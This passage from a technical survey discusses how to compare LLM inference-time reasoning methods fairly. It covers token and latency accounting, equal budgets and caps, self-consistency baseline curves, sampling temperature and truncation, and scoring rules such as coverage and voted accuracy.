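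Kim and colleagues then sent many requests to the same server and measured the time within which 99% of them finished. By this measure, beam search was slower by a factor of 1.64 on average, because each request occupied so much of the hardware that others had to queue. Waiting times are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the hardware and the load.

Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, propose counting both the tokens and the time a method uses. They note that earlier work on dividing compute among questions mostly counted only tokens. Time matters particularly for agents, which make many calls per task, so small delays add up.

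### Costs missing from the count

A count of generated tokens can miss a judge that uses a large part of the compute. Kim and colleagues used a separate 7-billion-parameter model to score partial solutions, and it occupied two of their four graphics processors. Because this model returns scores rather than text, a token count would omit the work done on half of the hardware. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their analysis of the Game of 24 search by listing the budgets for proposing and judging separately.

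Some judges use little compute. Jin and colleagues' controller has about 211,000 parameters and takes less than a millisecond per decision. Preparing it took more compute, because for one of the models they collected 12,060 full solutions to train and test the controller. Compute per question doesn't include that work, which matters less as the controller handles more questions.

Reasoning is harder to count when the model runs behind an API. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single model call with several multi-agent designs at equal budgets of thinking tokens. They define these as the tokens of intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers, so the budget doesn't count the tokens agents process when they reread each other's messages. They could enforce the budget on open models but could only request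 one from Google's Gemini 2.5. Google's documentation describes the setting as a guide, not a hard limit.

Tran and Kiela requested 10,000 thinking tokens per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions that require combining several facts. The table shows the results, with visible tokens estimated from word counts.

| Method | Requested | Reported by the API | Visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
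| Single call | 10,000 | 1,687 | 359 |
| Agents working in sequence | 10,000 | 1,681 | 977 |
| Debate | 10,000 | 4,390 | 1,686 |

For the single call, the API reported 4.7 times as many tokens as the visible text contained. Raising the request from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens increased the reported count from 637 to 1,687, but the visible reasoning stayed at about 350 to 360 tokens. Tran and Kiela call the reported counts inflated and suggest that they include steps the API never shows. The same gap would appear if the API returned only a summary of the reasoning, in which case the reported count could be accurate and the visible text misleading. We can't tell from these data which explanation is correct.

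Either way, methods given the same requested budget used different amounts of compute. Debate used 2.6 times as many reported tokens as the single call. The agents in sequence used nearly the same number of tokens as the single call by the API's count, but produced 2.7 times as much visible reasoning.

Very small requests caused the opposite problem. When 100 tokens were requested from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the single call used 84 and the sequential agents used 320. A likely reason is that dividing such a small budget among several calls gives each call less than the model's minimum.

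Tran and Kiela matched the methods by requested budget because it was the only quantity they could set. This makes the experiment easy to repeat, but methods with the same requested budget can use different amounts of compute. Readers also need the reported counts to see how much the methods' actual use differed.

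## How are two methods brought to the same budget?

After choosing a unit, researchers must still decide whether to hold equal the number of calls, the maximum each method may use, or the amount it actually uses. The strictest comparisons measure each method's accuracy over a range of budgets instead of fixing one.

### Equal calls

The simplest way is to give both methods the same number of model calls. The original debate with three copies of the model and two rounds uses six calls, so it is compared with a vote among six separate reasoning chains. Jie Huang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on GSM8K, and debate did no better than the vote (as cited in Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*).

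Giving two methods the same number of calls is fair only if the calls are about equally long. In Mirzaei's version of best-of-N, for example, the ninth call only named a candidate. Matching the number of calls would give voting a whole extra solution to make up for that one short reply.

### Equal caps

A cap limits the resources a method may use on each question. A cap set in tokens takes some care to enforce because the length of an answer isn't known in advance. *BOSS* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a worst-case check. Before each call, the program adds up the tokens used so far, the length of the next prompt and the maximum length of the next output, and it makes the call only if the sum is within the cap.

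No method can exceed the token budget under this rule, but most use less than it allows. Chang and colleagues gave ten methods the same cap of 4,000 tokens per question, including prompts. They ran every method on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and averaged accuracy over four tests. Seven of the ten methods appear here.

| Method | How it works | Tokens used, on average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
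| Chain of thought | one greedy chain | 846 | 53.8% |
| First Finish Search | runs chains side by side, returns the first to finish | 2,168 | 56.6% |
| Adaptive-Consistency | samples until the vote is clear | 2,508 | 58.6% |
| TALE-EP | fits the length of the reasoning to the question | 3,074 | 59.1% |
| Self-consistency | samples until no further chain fits | 3,721 | 57.7% |
| League | samples, then compares answers in pairs, in fixed proportions | 3,853 | 58.9% |
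| BOSS | samples, then compares in pairs once few new answers appear | 3,947 | 60.5% |

Several of these methods stop early by design. Self-consistency doesn't, but it still can't use the whole cap. Each chain may run to 1,024 tokens, so the program won't start another when only 1,000 tokens of the budget remain, even though an average chain and its prompt together need only about 850.

Chang and colleagues propose BOSS, which beats Adaptive-Consistency by 1.9 points under the shared cap but uses 57% more tokens. They therefore compared it again with three competing methods, this time at roughly equal average token use.

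| Rival | BOSS's lead at the same cap | BOSS's lead at the same average cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Consistency | 1.9 points | −0.2 points | about 2,500 tokens |
| TALE-EP | 1.4 points | 0.3 points | about 3,100 tokens |
| League | 1.6 points | 1.4 points | about 3,850 tokens |

BOSS's whole lead over Adaptive-Consistency, and most of its lead over TALE-EP, came from using more of the token allowance. League had already used nearly as many tokens as BOSS, so BOSS's lead over League hardly changed. Comparing methods at the same cap is still relevant for a developer who has a fixed allowance per question and saves nothing by leaving part of it unused, but it can't show that BOSS makes better use of each token.

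Caps equalize token use only when they are tight. Tran and Kiela capped thinking tokens for Qwen3-30B on FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several facts. At a cap of 500, every method averaged between 474 and 500 tokens. At a cap of 10,000, a single call averaged 1,307, debate 4,061, and an ensemble of separate answers with a judge 5,571. The single call and the ensemble both scored 26.3%. The unequal token use strengthens the case for the single call, which did as well with about a quarter of the tokens. If the single call had scored lower, readers could not tell whether the ensemble was a better method or had only benefited from using more tokens.

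Papers sometimes describe an equal cap as equal compute. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compares parallel chains with a series of revisions under a "matched compute guarantee", which allows each method six outputs of up to 4,096 tokens, or 24,576 in total. Dividing accuracy by the paper's figures for accuracy per thousand tokens gives about 4,250 tokens for the revisions and 4,380 for the parallel chains. If these counts include everything the model generated, each method used less than a fifth of its allowance, so the cap wasn't what made their token use nearly equal.

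In another experiment, Sharma and Chopra used budget forcing, which keeps a model writing until it has used the required number of tokens. This equalises token use, but it can handicap a method that would have stopped at a right answer, because the model has to continue and may replace that answer with a wrong one.

A cap that is too tight causes a different problem, because an answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong. A cap that few answers reach avoids this. Mirzaei limited every call to 1,024 tokens. On the competition problems of MATH-500, methods that rely on a single answer lost 10% or more of their answers to the cap in some settings, while best-of-N and debate lost well under 1%, because they need only some of their attempts to finish. With a 7-billion-parameter model, best-of-N scored 2.4 points below the self-consistency curve on all 150 questions, but 2.7 points above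 it on the 109 questions for which every method and every baseline chain gave a readable answer. Those 109 are the shorter and easier questions, so neither figure is clearly the right one.

Researchers can also apply caps after the models have answered. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) ran six models on mathematics problems with a limit of 256,000 tokens, then simulated caps from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens by marking every longer answer as wrong and counting it as using the full cap. All the caps are tested on the same outputs, so random differences between runs can't affect the comparison between caps. But the simulation can't show whether a model would have written less if it had been told its limit.

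### The baseline curve

A stricter approach compares each method with the self-consistency curve at the cost that the method really incurred. Mirzaei does this with a single pool of chains per question:

1. Sample K = 16 independent chains for each question, and store each one's final answer and length.
2. Choose a vote size N, and draw N of the 16 chains at random without replacement.
3. Take the most common answer among them. Record whether it is right, and add up the lengths of those same N chains.
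4. Repeat the draw 200 times, then average accuracy and cost over all draws and questions. This gives one point on the curve.
5. Do the same for N = 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16, and connect the points with straight lines.
6. Find the rival method's average cost on the curve and read off the accuracy there.

Suppose we draw three chains for the problem about Henry's bicycle trip, with lengths of 250, 300 and 350 tokens and answers of 25, 40 and 25. The majority answer is 25, which is correct, and the three chains use 900 tokens in total. Because accuracy and token count come from the same draw, each pair of numbers describes a vote that could have happened.

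Chains are drawn without replacement so that none is counted twice in the same vote. Any N of 16 independent chains are also independent of each other, so a draw is equivalent to a fresh run of self-consistency with N chains. The pool also saves compute, since separate runs for the eight vote sizes would need 52 chains per question instead of 16. The estimates are least reliable at the largest vote sizes. At N = 16 the pool contains only one possible set of chains, so there is nothing to average over.

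A rival's cost usually falls between two points. If those points have costs c₁ and c₂ and accuracies A₁ and A₂, the baseline accuracy at cost c is

A₁ + (A₂ − A₁) × (c − c₁) / (c₂ − c₁).

Linear interpolation slightly favours the rival, because accuracy rises quickly over the first few chains and then flattens, so a straight line between two measured points runs below the real curve. In the earlier example, where each chain has a 60% chance of being right and there is only one possible wrong answer, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time with three chains and 68.3% with five. Interpolating between one chain and five gives 64.1% for three, which is 0.7 percentage points too low. The error is smaller when the measured points are closer together.

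Mirzaei's result for Self-Refine on GSM8K, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, shows how much the choice of baseline can matter.

| Method | Tokens written | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled chain | 297 | 70.1% |
| One greedy chain | 292 | 72.0% |
| Self-Refine, three rounds | 1,784 | 72.0% |
| Self-consistency at the same cost | 1,784 | 78.3% |

Self-Refine scores 1.9 points higher than one sampled chain but 6.3 points lower than a vote that uses the same number of tokens. Six chains use almost exactly as many tokens as Self-Refine (1,784), so interpolation barely affects the 6.3-point gap. The 1.9-point gain doesn't seem to come from refinement, because Self-Refine ran greedily and a single greedy chain had the same accuracy with a sixth of the tokens.

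The curve also shows how many tokens the vote needs to reach a given accuracy. In *Beyond the Frontier*, Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) report their search method's gains both as higher accuracy for the same tokens and as the same accuracy for fewer tokens. The second measure can make a small advantage sound large when the curve is flat. In Mirzaei's test, self-consistency needed an increase from 2,539 tokens to 4,749 to gain its last 1.7 points. A method that reached that final accuracy with 2,539 tokens would be 1.7 points more accurate than self-consistency at the same budget, or would use 47% fewer tokens for the same accuracy.

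Matching budgets depends on measuring the compute each method uses, which can differ greatly from the amount calculated from its settings. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) labels each of its token figures as measured or configured. It also separates baselines with a similar budget from reference points that use more tokens. The method it tests uses about 1,500 tokens per GSM8K problem, and self-consistency with three chains used 831. At that rate, five chains would use nearly as many tokens as the tested method, so they make a near-equal comparison. Votes among ten or forty chains show only what self-consistency can achieve with a larger budget.

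### When the method decides how much to spend

Some methods don't use a fixed amount of compute that can be matched in advance. Reflexion never retried with Mirzaei's 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the same code retried on 69% of MATH-500 questions with the 3-billion-parameter model. In that run it used 2,592 tokens per question, eight times as many as with the smaller model on GSM8K. Reflexion can still be compared with the baseline curve, because the comparison requires only the average compute used, measured after the run. But readers can't learn much about reflection from the accuracy figure unless they also know how often the model reflected.

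Mirzaei therefore also ran a version of Reflexion that always reflected and retried. On GSM8K with the smallest model, the original was 3.9 points above the baseline curve, and the always-retry version was 5.0 points below it.

Matching methods on average token use also lets a method move tokens from easy questions to hard ones. Suppose a model always answers half of the questions correctly and has a 60% chance of answering each of the others correctly, again with a single wrong answer. Five chains for every question give an accuracy of 84.1%. One chain for each easy question and nine for each hard one use the same average budget and give 86.7%. A method that combined this allocation with self-criticism could beat ordinary self-consistency even if the criticism did nothing.

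One remedy is to match the budget question by question, giving the vote as many tokens on each question as the rival used. This removes the advantage, but only because the vote now benefits from the rival's estimates of which questions are hard. A more natural control is a vote that also decides when to stop. Adaptive-Consistency does this, and in Chang and colleagues' test it was 0.9 points more accurate than ordinary self-consistency while using a third fewer tokens. Whichever method they use, developers with a hard limit per question need to check the spread of token use as well as the average. Adaptive-Consistency averaged 2,508 tokens, but one question in ten took 3,868 or more.

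### Whole curves and Pareto fronts

The ranking of two methods can change with the token budget, so a paper that tests only one budget could favour either method. On the MATH benchmark, Chang and colleagues found that League trailed self-consistency by 2.1 points at a cap of 2,000 tokens, but led by 0.6 points at 4,000 and 1.8 points at 8,000. League needs enough tokens to generate several answers and then compare them.

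Two methods can be compared at the same budget by plotting the accuracy of each against the compute it uses. In Wang and colleagues' curves, debate among six copies of a model matches self-consistency for the first six calls, because the first round of a debate is six separate answers. Any difference after that comes from the later rounds.

Methods with several settings produce scattered points instead of one curve. These are usually summarized by the Pareto front. A configuration is on the front unless another one is at least as good on both accuracy and compute and better on at least one of them. In the table of seven methods above, chain of thought, First Finish Search, Adaptive-Consistency, TALE-EP and BOSS are on the front. Self-consistency is off the front because Adaptive-Consistency is more accurate and uses less compute, and League is off it because TALE-EP has the same two advantages.

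Wunderlich and colleagues computed a front for 34 configurations of four methods, using Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They measured cost as estimated running time. In mixture-of-agents, one of the four methods, several copies of the model write answers, further layers of copies combine them, and a final call writes the result. The best mixture-of-agents configuration scored 71.4%, against 70.0% for debate and 68.7% for self-consistency. Self-consistency reached its maximum with ten chains, so it would probably not have matched mixture-of-agents with a larger budget.

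One weakness of the front is that Wunderlich and colleagues picked the best configurations on the same 1,000 questions on which they report the scores. Each score has a margin of error of about three points. If ten configurations were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would on average be about two points too high. The effect on comparisons is smaller, since all configurations were tested on the same questions. But debate and mixture-of-agents have more chances of a lucky result than self-consistency, because they each have two settings to vary and it has one. Debate's lead of 1.3 points could easily be luck. The case for mixture-of-agents is stronger, because its lead was twice as large and it also did best on a second benchmark.

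### The budget for tuning

Choosing a method's settings by its score on the test questions uses the true answers, but the method's token count doesn't show this. The method then gets credit for settings that happened to suit those questions. The standard remedy is held-out tuning, in which researchers choose the settings on a separate set of questions and fix them before running the test.

The baselines need the same tuning as the new method. Chang and colleagues tuned every adjustable method on held-out questions, including the number of parallel chains in First Finish Search and League's split between sampling and comparing. But a shared procedure doesn't guarantee equal effort. BOSS has several adjustable thresholds, and changing only the one for stopping sampling moved its average accuracy between 59.4% and 60.5%. That range is nearly as large as its lead over TALE-EP at the same cap.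 A stricter rule would allow each method the same number of trial configurations, or the same number of tokens for trying them. Effort on prompts is harder to equalise, since an author may spend far longer wording the new method's prompt than the baseline's.

Mirzaei tuned nothing and used one configuration per method for all models and both benchmarks. This prevents the test answers from influencing the settings. It may also understate the performance of methods that depend on good settings, while affecting self-consistency less because it has little to tune.

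Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, compare ways of choosing how many copies of a model should take part in a debate, giving each the same number of tokens for tuning. Their own rule predicts the best number from single-copy runs with different length limits, while the competing rules require trial debates. The tokens covered 26 to 79 questions for the single-copy runs but only one or two for the trial debates. At that small budget, their rule chose better than its competitors, and its accuracy was within 1.4% of that of the best group size. The advantage should shrink as the tuning budget grows and the other rules can run more trials.

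The more questions the tuned settings are used for, the fewer tokens tuning adds to each answer. Trying ten configurations on 200 questions at 2,000 tokens per question takes 4 million tokens. Spread over a test of 150 questions, that is almost 27,000 tokens per question, far more than most of the methods use to answer one. Spread over a million questions, it is four tokens per question. It is therefore reasonable to leave tuning out of the count when the settings carry over to new tasks, but not when a method has to be tuned again for each task.

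## How does sampling temperature affect a comparison?

Two methods with the same budget can differ in temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks an unlikely token. Temperature affects how accurate a single answer is, how long it is, and how much repeated answers differ. A value that suits one method can therefore put another at a disadvantage.

### How temperature works

At each step, the model gives every token a score. The software divides the scores by the temperature T and turns them into probabilities with the softmax formula. For a token with score z<sub>i</sub>, the probability is

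p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top token has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 67%.

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
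| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

The formula can't divide by zero, so software treats temperature 0 as an instruction to take the top token.

Temperature changes the gaps between tokens' probabilities but not their order. Small changes in these probabilities compound over a long answer. If a model made this choice ten times in a row, it would pick the top token every time in 24% of answers at T = 0.5, in 1.7% at T = 1 and in 0.1% at T = 2.

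Real vocabularies can have more than 100,000 tokens, which makes high temperatures riskier than the small example suggests. Suppose one sensible token has a score of 15 and 100,000 nonsensical ones have a score of 0. The sensible token has a probability of 97% at T = 1 but only 18% at T = 1.5.

Many systems therefore also truncate the list, dropping unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. These settings interact with temperature. In the three-token example, a top-p of 0.9 keeps two tokens at T = 1, because together they have 91% of the probability. At T = 2 the same two have only 81%, so top-p keeps all three.

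Two runs at the same temperature can behave very differently if their truncation settings differ, so a report of the temperature is incomplete without them. In *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025), an automatic judge compared stories by Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, with stories the same model wrote at temperature 1 without truncation. With top-p, the win rate fell from 62% at temperature 1 to 4% at temperature 1.5. With min-p, it barely changed, from 57% to 58%. Reasoning tasks show the same problem. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), top-k and untruncated sampling collapsed on every task at temperature 1.5, while two other truncation rules stayed almost flat.

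### The best temperature depends on the measure

In a hypothetical test with two questions, a model at a low temperature answers the first correctly with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0. At a high temperature, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.1. The table shows the expected score, assuming each question has only one wrong answer.

| Measure | Low temperature | High temperature |
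|---|---|---|
| One sample | 45% | 42.5% |
| Majority vote, three samples | 48.6% | 43.6% |
| Majority vote, very many samples | 50% | 50% |
| Coverage, two samples | 49.5% | 56.4% |
| Coverage, ten samples | 50% | 83% |

The low temperature is better for a single answer and for a small vote. A very large vote gets the first question right and the second wrong at both temperatures, so they tie. If the wrong answers to the second question were so varied that no single one reached 10% of samples, a very large vote at the high temperature would get that question right too.

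Coverage counts a question as solved if any sample is right. At the high temperature, at least one of ten attempts at the second question is right with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%, whereas making more attempts at the low temperature doesn't help.

*When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) shows that the best temperature for a whole test changes with the number of samples, k, only because the questions differ. For a single question with success probability p, coverage over k independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, which always increases with p, so the temperature with the highest p is best for every k. Across a whole test, the easy questions are solved at any temperature as k grows, and the hard ones determine which temperature is best. The usual explanation, that more samples reward variety, is therefore incomplete.

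The best temperature usually rises with the number of samples. In OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a model for writing programs, one model did best at about 0.2 with one sample and about 0.8 with a hundred, as Jeong recounts. But Jeong also constructs a case in which the best temperature falls. A fifth of the questions have a success probability of 0.7 − 0.6t at temperature t, and the rest have 0.2 + 0.6t. With one sample, t = 1 is best because the larger group does best there. However, the smaller group succeeds only 10% of the time at that temperature, so with more samples the best temperature drops, to 0.72 for three samples and towards 0.42 for very many.

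### What experiments have found

Early evidence suggested that temperature has little effect on accuracy. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) tested nine models on multiple-choice questions with five prompting techniques and found no statistically significant change in accuracy between temperatures 0 and 1. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) objects that averaging over the techniques may have hidden gains with some and losses with others. However, Renze and Guven report that their result seemed to hold across techniques.

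Some newer models show the same pattern. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), four open models answered 1,094 questions at temperatures 0 and 1, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point. But on mechanical engineering tasks in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model fell from 54% at temperature 0 to 42% at temperature 1. A reasoning model in the same test improved as the temperature rose.

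Temperature can affect coverage even when average accuracy stays flat. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) drew 1,024 answers per question at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer. They used four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and five benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and reasoning about people's beliefs. For the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature. Coverage was also similar for small numbers of samples, but it differed more between temperatures as the number grew, because the model solved some hard questions at one temperature and not at another.

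Averaged over the models and benchmarks, pooling the answers from all temperatures gave 7.3 points more coverage than 1,024 answers at temperature 0.6. But the pool contains twelve times as many answers, so this comparison has the same flaw as many in the previous sections. Some of the apparent differences between temperatures may also be due to chance. In Wu and colleagues' case study, the model solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts would fail about 14% of the time.

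Wu and colleagues made one comparison in which single-temperature and multi-temperature sampling used about the same number of samples. It tested the 4-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. At temperature 0.7, drawing 13,312 answers solved no more problems than drawing 1,024, after GPT-5 had rejected correct answers that came from invalid reasoning. Spreading the samples over several temperatures solved two more problems, a gain of 6.67 points. The headline gain for this model and test is 13.3 points, but its baseline used temperature 0.6. Half of that gain could apparently have come from choosing 0.7 instead.

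Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) ran the fairer test in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, using equal numbers of samples throughout. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models and three benchmarks. From these answers they estimated the probability of answering each question correctly at each temperature, then calculated the best way to divide a given number of samples among temperatures.

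For nearly all questions, either the greedy answer was right and success declined as the temperature rose, or the greedy answer was wrong and success rose to a single peak before declining. The ideal division of samples among temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples, but most of that advantage disappeared when the single temperature was tuned to the number of samples. Dividing samples evenly among temperatures, as Wu and colleagues did, was slightly worse than using the tuned temperature. Spreading samples across temperatures is therefore reasonable for someone who can't tune, but a paper that proposes it should compare it with a single tuned temperature.

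Methods that have to pick one answer can also need a different temperature as the number of samples grows. *CarBoN* (Tang, Chen and Cavallaro, 2025) introduced a version of best-of-N that fits a temperature to each question. The model generates half of its answers at temperature 0.8, and a second model scores them. The method then finds the temperature and the shift in token scores that make the best-scoring answers most probable, and uses both to generate the remaining half. The fitted temperature rose with the number of samples and, for all four models, with difficulty across the five levels of MATH-500.

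A search over fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6 with Llama 3.2 1B showed a similar pattern. Low temperatures reached their best accuracy with few samples, and higher temperatures gained more from additional samples, but accuracy dropped sharply at 1.6.

These results are weaker evidence for adjusting the temperature than they seem. When Tang and colleagues fitted only the temperature, accuracy with 256 samples fell from 50.8% to 50.6% for the Llama model and from 76.8% to 76.6% for a Qwen model trained for mathematics. When they also fitted the shift, it rose to 51.8% and 77.8%. A likely reason temperature alone didn't help is that the fitted value reflects how varied the best-scoring answers are, and isn't necessarily the one that gives the highest accuracy.

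The evidence on how temperature affects majority voting is mixed. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) reports that, for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the best temperature changed with the number of samples. The best temperature also differed between models and tended to be higher for those whose training data resembled the task. In *The Path of Least Resistance* (2026), however, self-consistency with another 7-billion-parameter model scored between 88.0% and 89.4% on MATH-500 at every temperature from 0.2 to 1. The size of the effect therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

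### Temperature also changes the budget

Temperature can change how many tokens a model writes, so two runs with the same number of samples may use different amounts of compute. The largest effects come from loops, in which a model repeats the same passage until it reaches its length limit. Greedy decoding can make loops worse, probably because it always picks the most likely next token, and repeated text makes another repetition the most likely continuation.

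In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of sampling temperature on reasoning models whose stored numbers had been rounded to two bits to save memory. The table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.6% | 65.0% |
| Answers with loops | 28.8% | 18.0% |
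| Answers that reached the limit | 26.2% | 13.2% |
| Average length in tokens | 10,248 | 7,325 |

At these lengths, five greedy answers use as many tokens as seven sampled ones, so assuming equal lengths in a token-matched comparison would get the budget wrong by 40%. Rounding to two bits is an extreme case, and raising the temperature does not fix a model that the rounding has badly damaged. The 8-billion-parameter version looped in more than 90% of its answers at both temperatures.

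The effect can also go the other way. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's chains on competition mathematics were about 20% longer at temperature 0.6 than with greedy decoding, while accuracy fell from 66.7% to 60.0%. That test had only 60 questions. In Mirzaei's GSM8K run with the smallest model, greedy and sampled chains were almost the same length.

Tan and colleagues found that average answer length also varied between truncation rules, and that their own rule often produced the shortest answers. Researchers therefore need to measure token use again whenever they change the temperature or truncation, even if the prompt and the number of calls stay the same.

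### Greedy baselines and sampled methods

Many papers compare a method that samples at a temperature of about 0.7 with a single greedy chain of thought. Because the two differ in temperature as well as method, part of any gain over the greedy baseline may come from sampling. A method that scores below the baseline may still have improved on the sampled answers it started with.

As a control, researchers can run one chain of thought at the method's own temperature. The difference in accuracy between the greedy chain and this sampled chain measures the effect of temperature, and the difference between the sampled chain and the full method measures what the method adds. For self-consistency, the control needs no extra computation because it is the first point on the baseline curve. Averaging accuracy over all the chains in the pool gives a more precise estimate than a single run.

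Mirzaei used temperature 0 for chain of thought, Self-Refine and Reflexion, and 0.7 for self-consistency, best-of-N and debate. The control gave these results, with differences calculated before rounding:

| Model and test | Greedy chain | One chain at 0.7 | Greedy minus sampled | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 70.1% | +1.9 points | −3.0 to +6.8 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 44.1% | +3.2 | −2.2 to +8.8 |
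| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 84.4% | −1.1 | −4.5 to +2.1 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 55.7% | +5.7 | +0.5 to +11.0 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 90.1% | −1.5 | −4.1 to +1.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 67.9% | −1.2 | −5.2 to +2.7 |

Greedy decoding scored higher in three settings and lower in the other three. Only the 5.7-point gap is statistically significant before correction (p = 0.031), and it is no longer significant after correcting for the number of methods tested in that setting (p = 0.204). These results show no general advantage for either temperature, though gaps of a few points in a particular setting remain possible.

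A gap of that size would matter a good deal. When the 3-billion-parameter model was run on MATH-500, a vote among sixteen chains scored 69.3%, which is 8.0 points above the greedy chain and 13.6 above the average sampled chain. A greedy baseline therefore understates the gain from voting by about two-fifths. With the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the vote scored 93.4%, which is 4.7 points above the greedy chain and 3.3 above the average sampled chain, so the greedy baseline overstates the gain. Researchers can't know the direction of the error without running the control.

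Mirzaei's design also has the reverse problem, since it compares greedy methods such as Self-Refine with a vote among sampled chains. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Self-Refine scored 3.6 points below the vote on GSM8K and 6.3 points below it on MATH-500 at equal compute. Greedy chains scored only 1.5 and 1.2 points below sampled ones on the same benchmarks, so starting from a greedy chain probably explains less than half of the shortfall. Running Self-Refine at a temperature of 0.7 would settle this, because temperature could affect the critiques and revisions differently from the first draft.

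The greedy chain still belongs in the results, because someone choosing a system wants to know whether a method beats the best single answer available, greedy or sampled. Reporting both requires one extra chain per question.

### One shared temperature or separate tuning?

Running every method at the same temperature removes this confound, but that temperature may suit one method better than another. In the two-question example, suppose a program can check answers, so that best-of-ten solves every question for which any sample is right. Best-of-ten then beats a single answer by 5 points at the low temperature and by 40 at the high one. If each method uses the temperature that suits it best, the lead is about 38 points. A researcher who used the low temperature for both would conclude that best-of-ten barely helps.

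Using the same temperature for every method is still useful for finding out why a method works, because only the procedure changes. To decide which method is better, it is fairer to tune the temperature separately for each one on held-out questions. The tuning should use the same measure as the final test. Tuning best-of-ten on single-sample accuracy, for example, would have chosen the wrong temperature.

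The temperature for self-consistency needs tuning at each vote size if the best value changes with the number of samples. Mirzaei ran the whole baseline curve at 0.7, and accuracy at some vote sizes might have been higher at another temperature. That would make the baseline slightly too weak and so favour the methods under test.

The held-out questions don't have to match the test exactly. Orly and colleagues found that the best temperature for coverage depended more on the number of samples than on the difficulty of individual questions. A small held-out set isn't enough to rank temperatures whose true scores are within a point of each other, but choosing the wrong one lowers the true score by at most a point.

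Tang and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.8 for their best-of-N baseline after a search on MATH-500, the same benchmark they used for their main results, and they didn't hold any questions out. This is less worrying than tuning only the new method, since the search helped the baseline, but their own method also drew the first half of its answers at 0.8.

If tuning the temperature separately for each method takes too much compute, a reasonable substitute is to run all methods at two or three shared temperatures and check whether the ranking holds. If the ranking changes between 0.3 and 0.9, it depends on the temperature as well as the methods.

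Some APIs fix the temperature, so every method, including the single-answer baseline, has to run at the provider's setting. The baseline should be the average accuracy over several answers per question, and the answers sampled for voting can be reused for this. Published greedy scores for the same model are not a substitute. It also helps to check how often repeated calls give different final answers. If they almost always agree, voting will rarely change the answer, and a poor result for voting may not apply at a higher temperature. Repeating the comparison on an open model at several temperatures can show whether the ranking of methods depends on temperature, although a different model may respond differently.

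Comparisons between models may need different temperatures too. The mechanical engineering study used temperature 0 for ordinary models and the default, usually about 1, for reasoning models, because the two kinds responded to temperature in opposite ways. This suits each kind of model reasonably well, but part of any difference between a model's reasoning and non-reasoning modes may come from temperature. Where the software allows it, running the non-reasoning mode at the reasoning mode's temperature would separate the two effects.

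## What counts as correct when a method produces several answers?

Two methods with the same compute budget and temperature can get very different scores if researchers count right answers differently. Suppose a model answers the problem about Henry's bicycle trip five times and writes 40, 25, 40, 25 and 40. The right answer is 25, and researchers could score these results in four ways.

- **Single-sample accuracy** is the share of samples that are right, here 40%.
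- **Coverage**, also called pass@k, is 100% if at least one of the k samples is right and 0% otherwise. Here it is 100%.
- **Voted accuracy** scores the most frequent answer. That is 40, so the score is 0%.
- **Selected accuracy** scores the one answer that the method submits. It is 100% if a judge picks one of the two chains that reached 25, and 0% if it picks any other.

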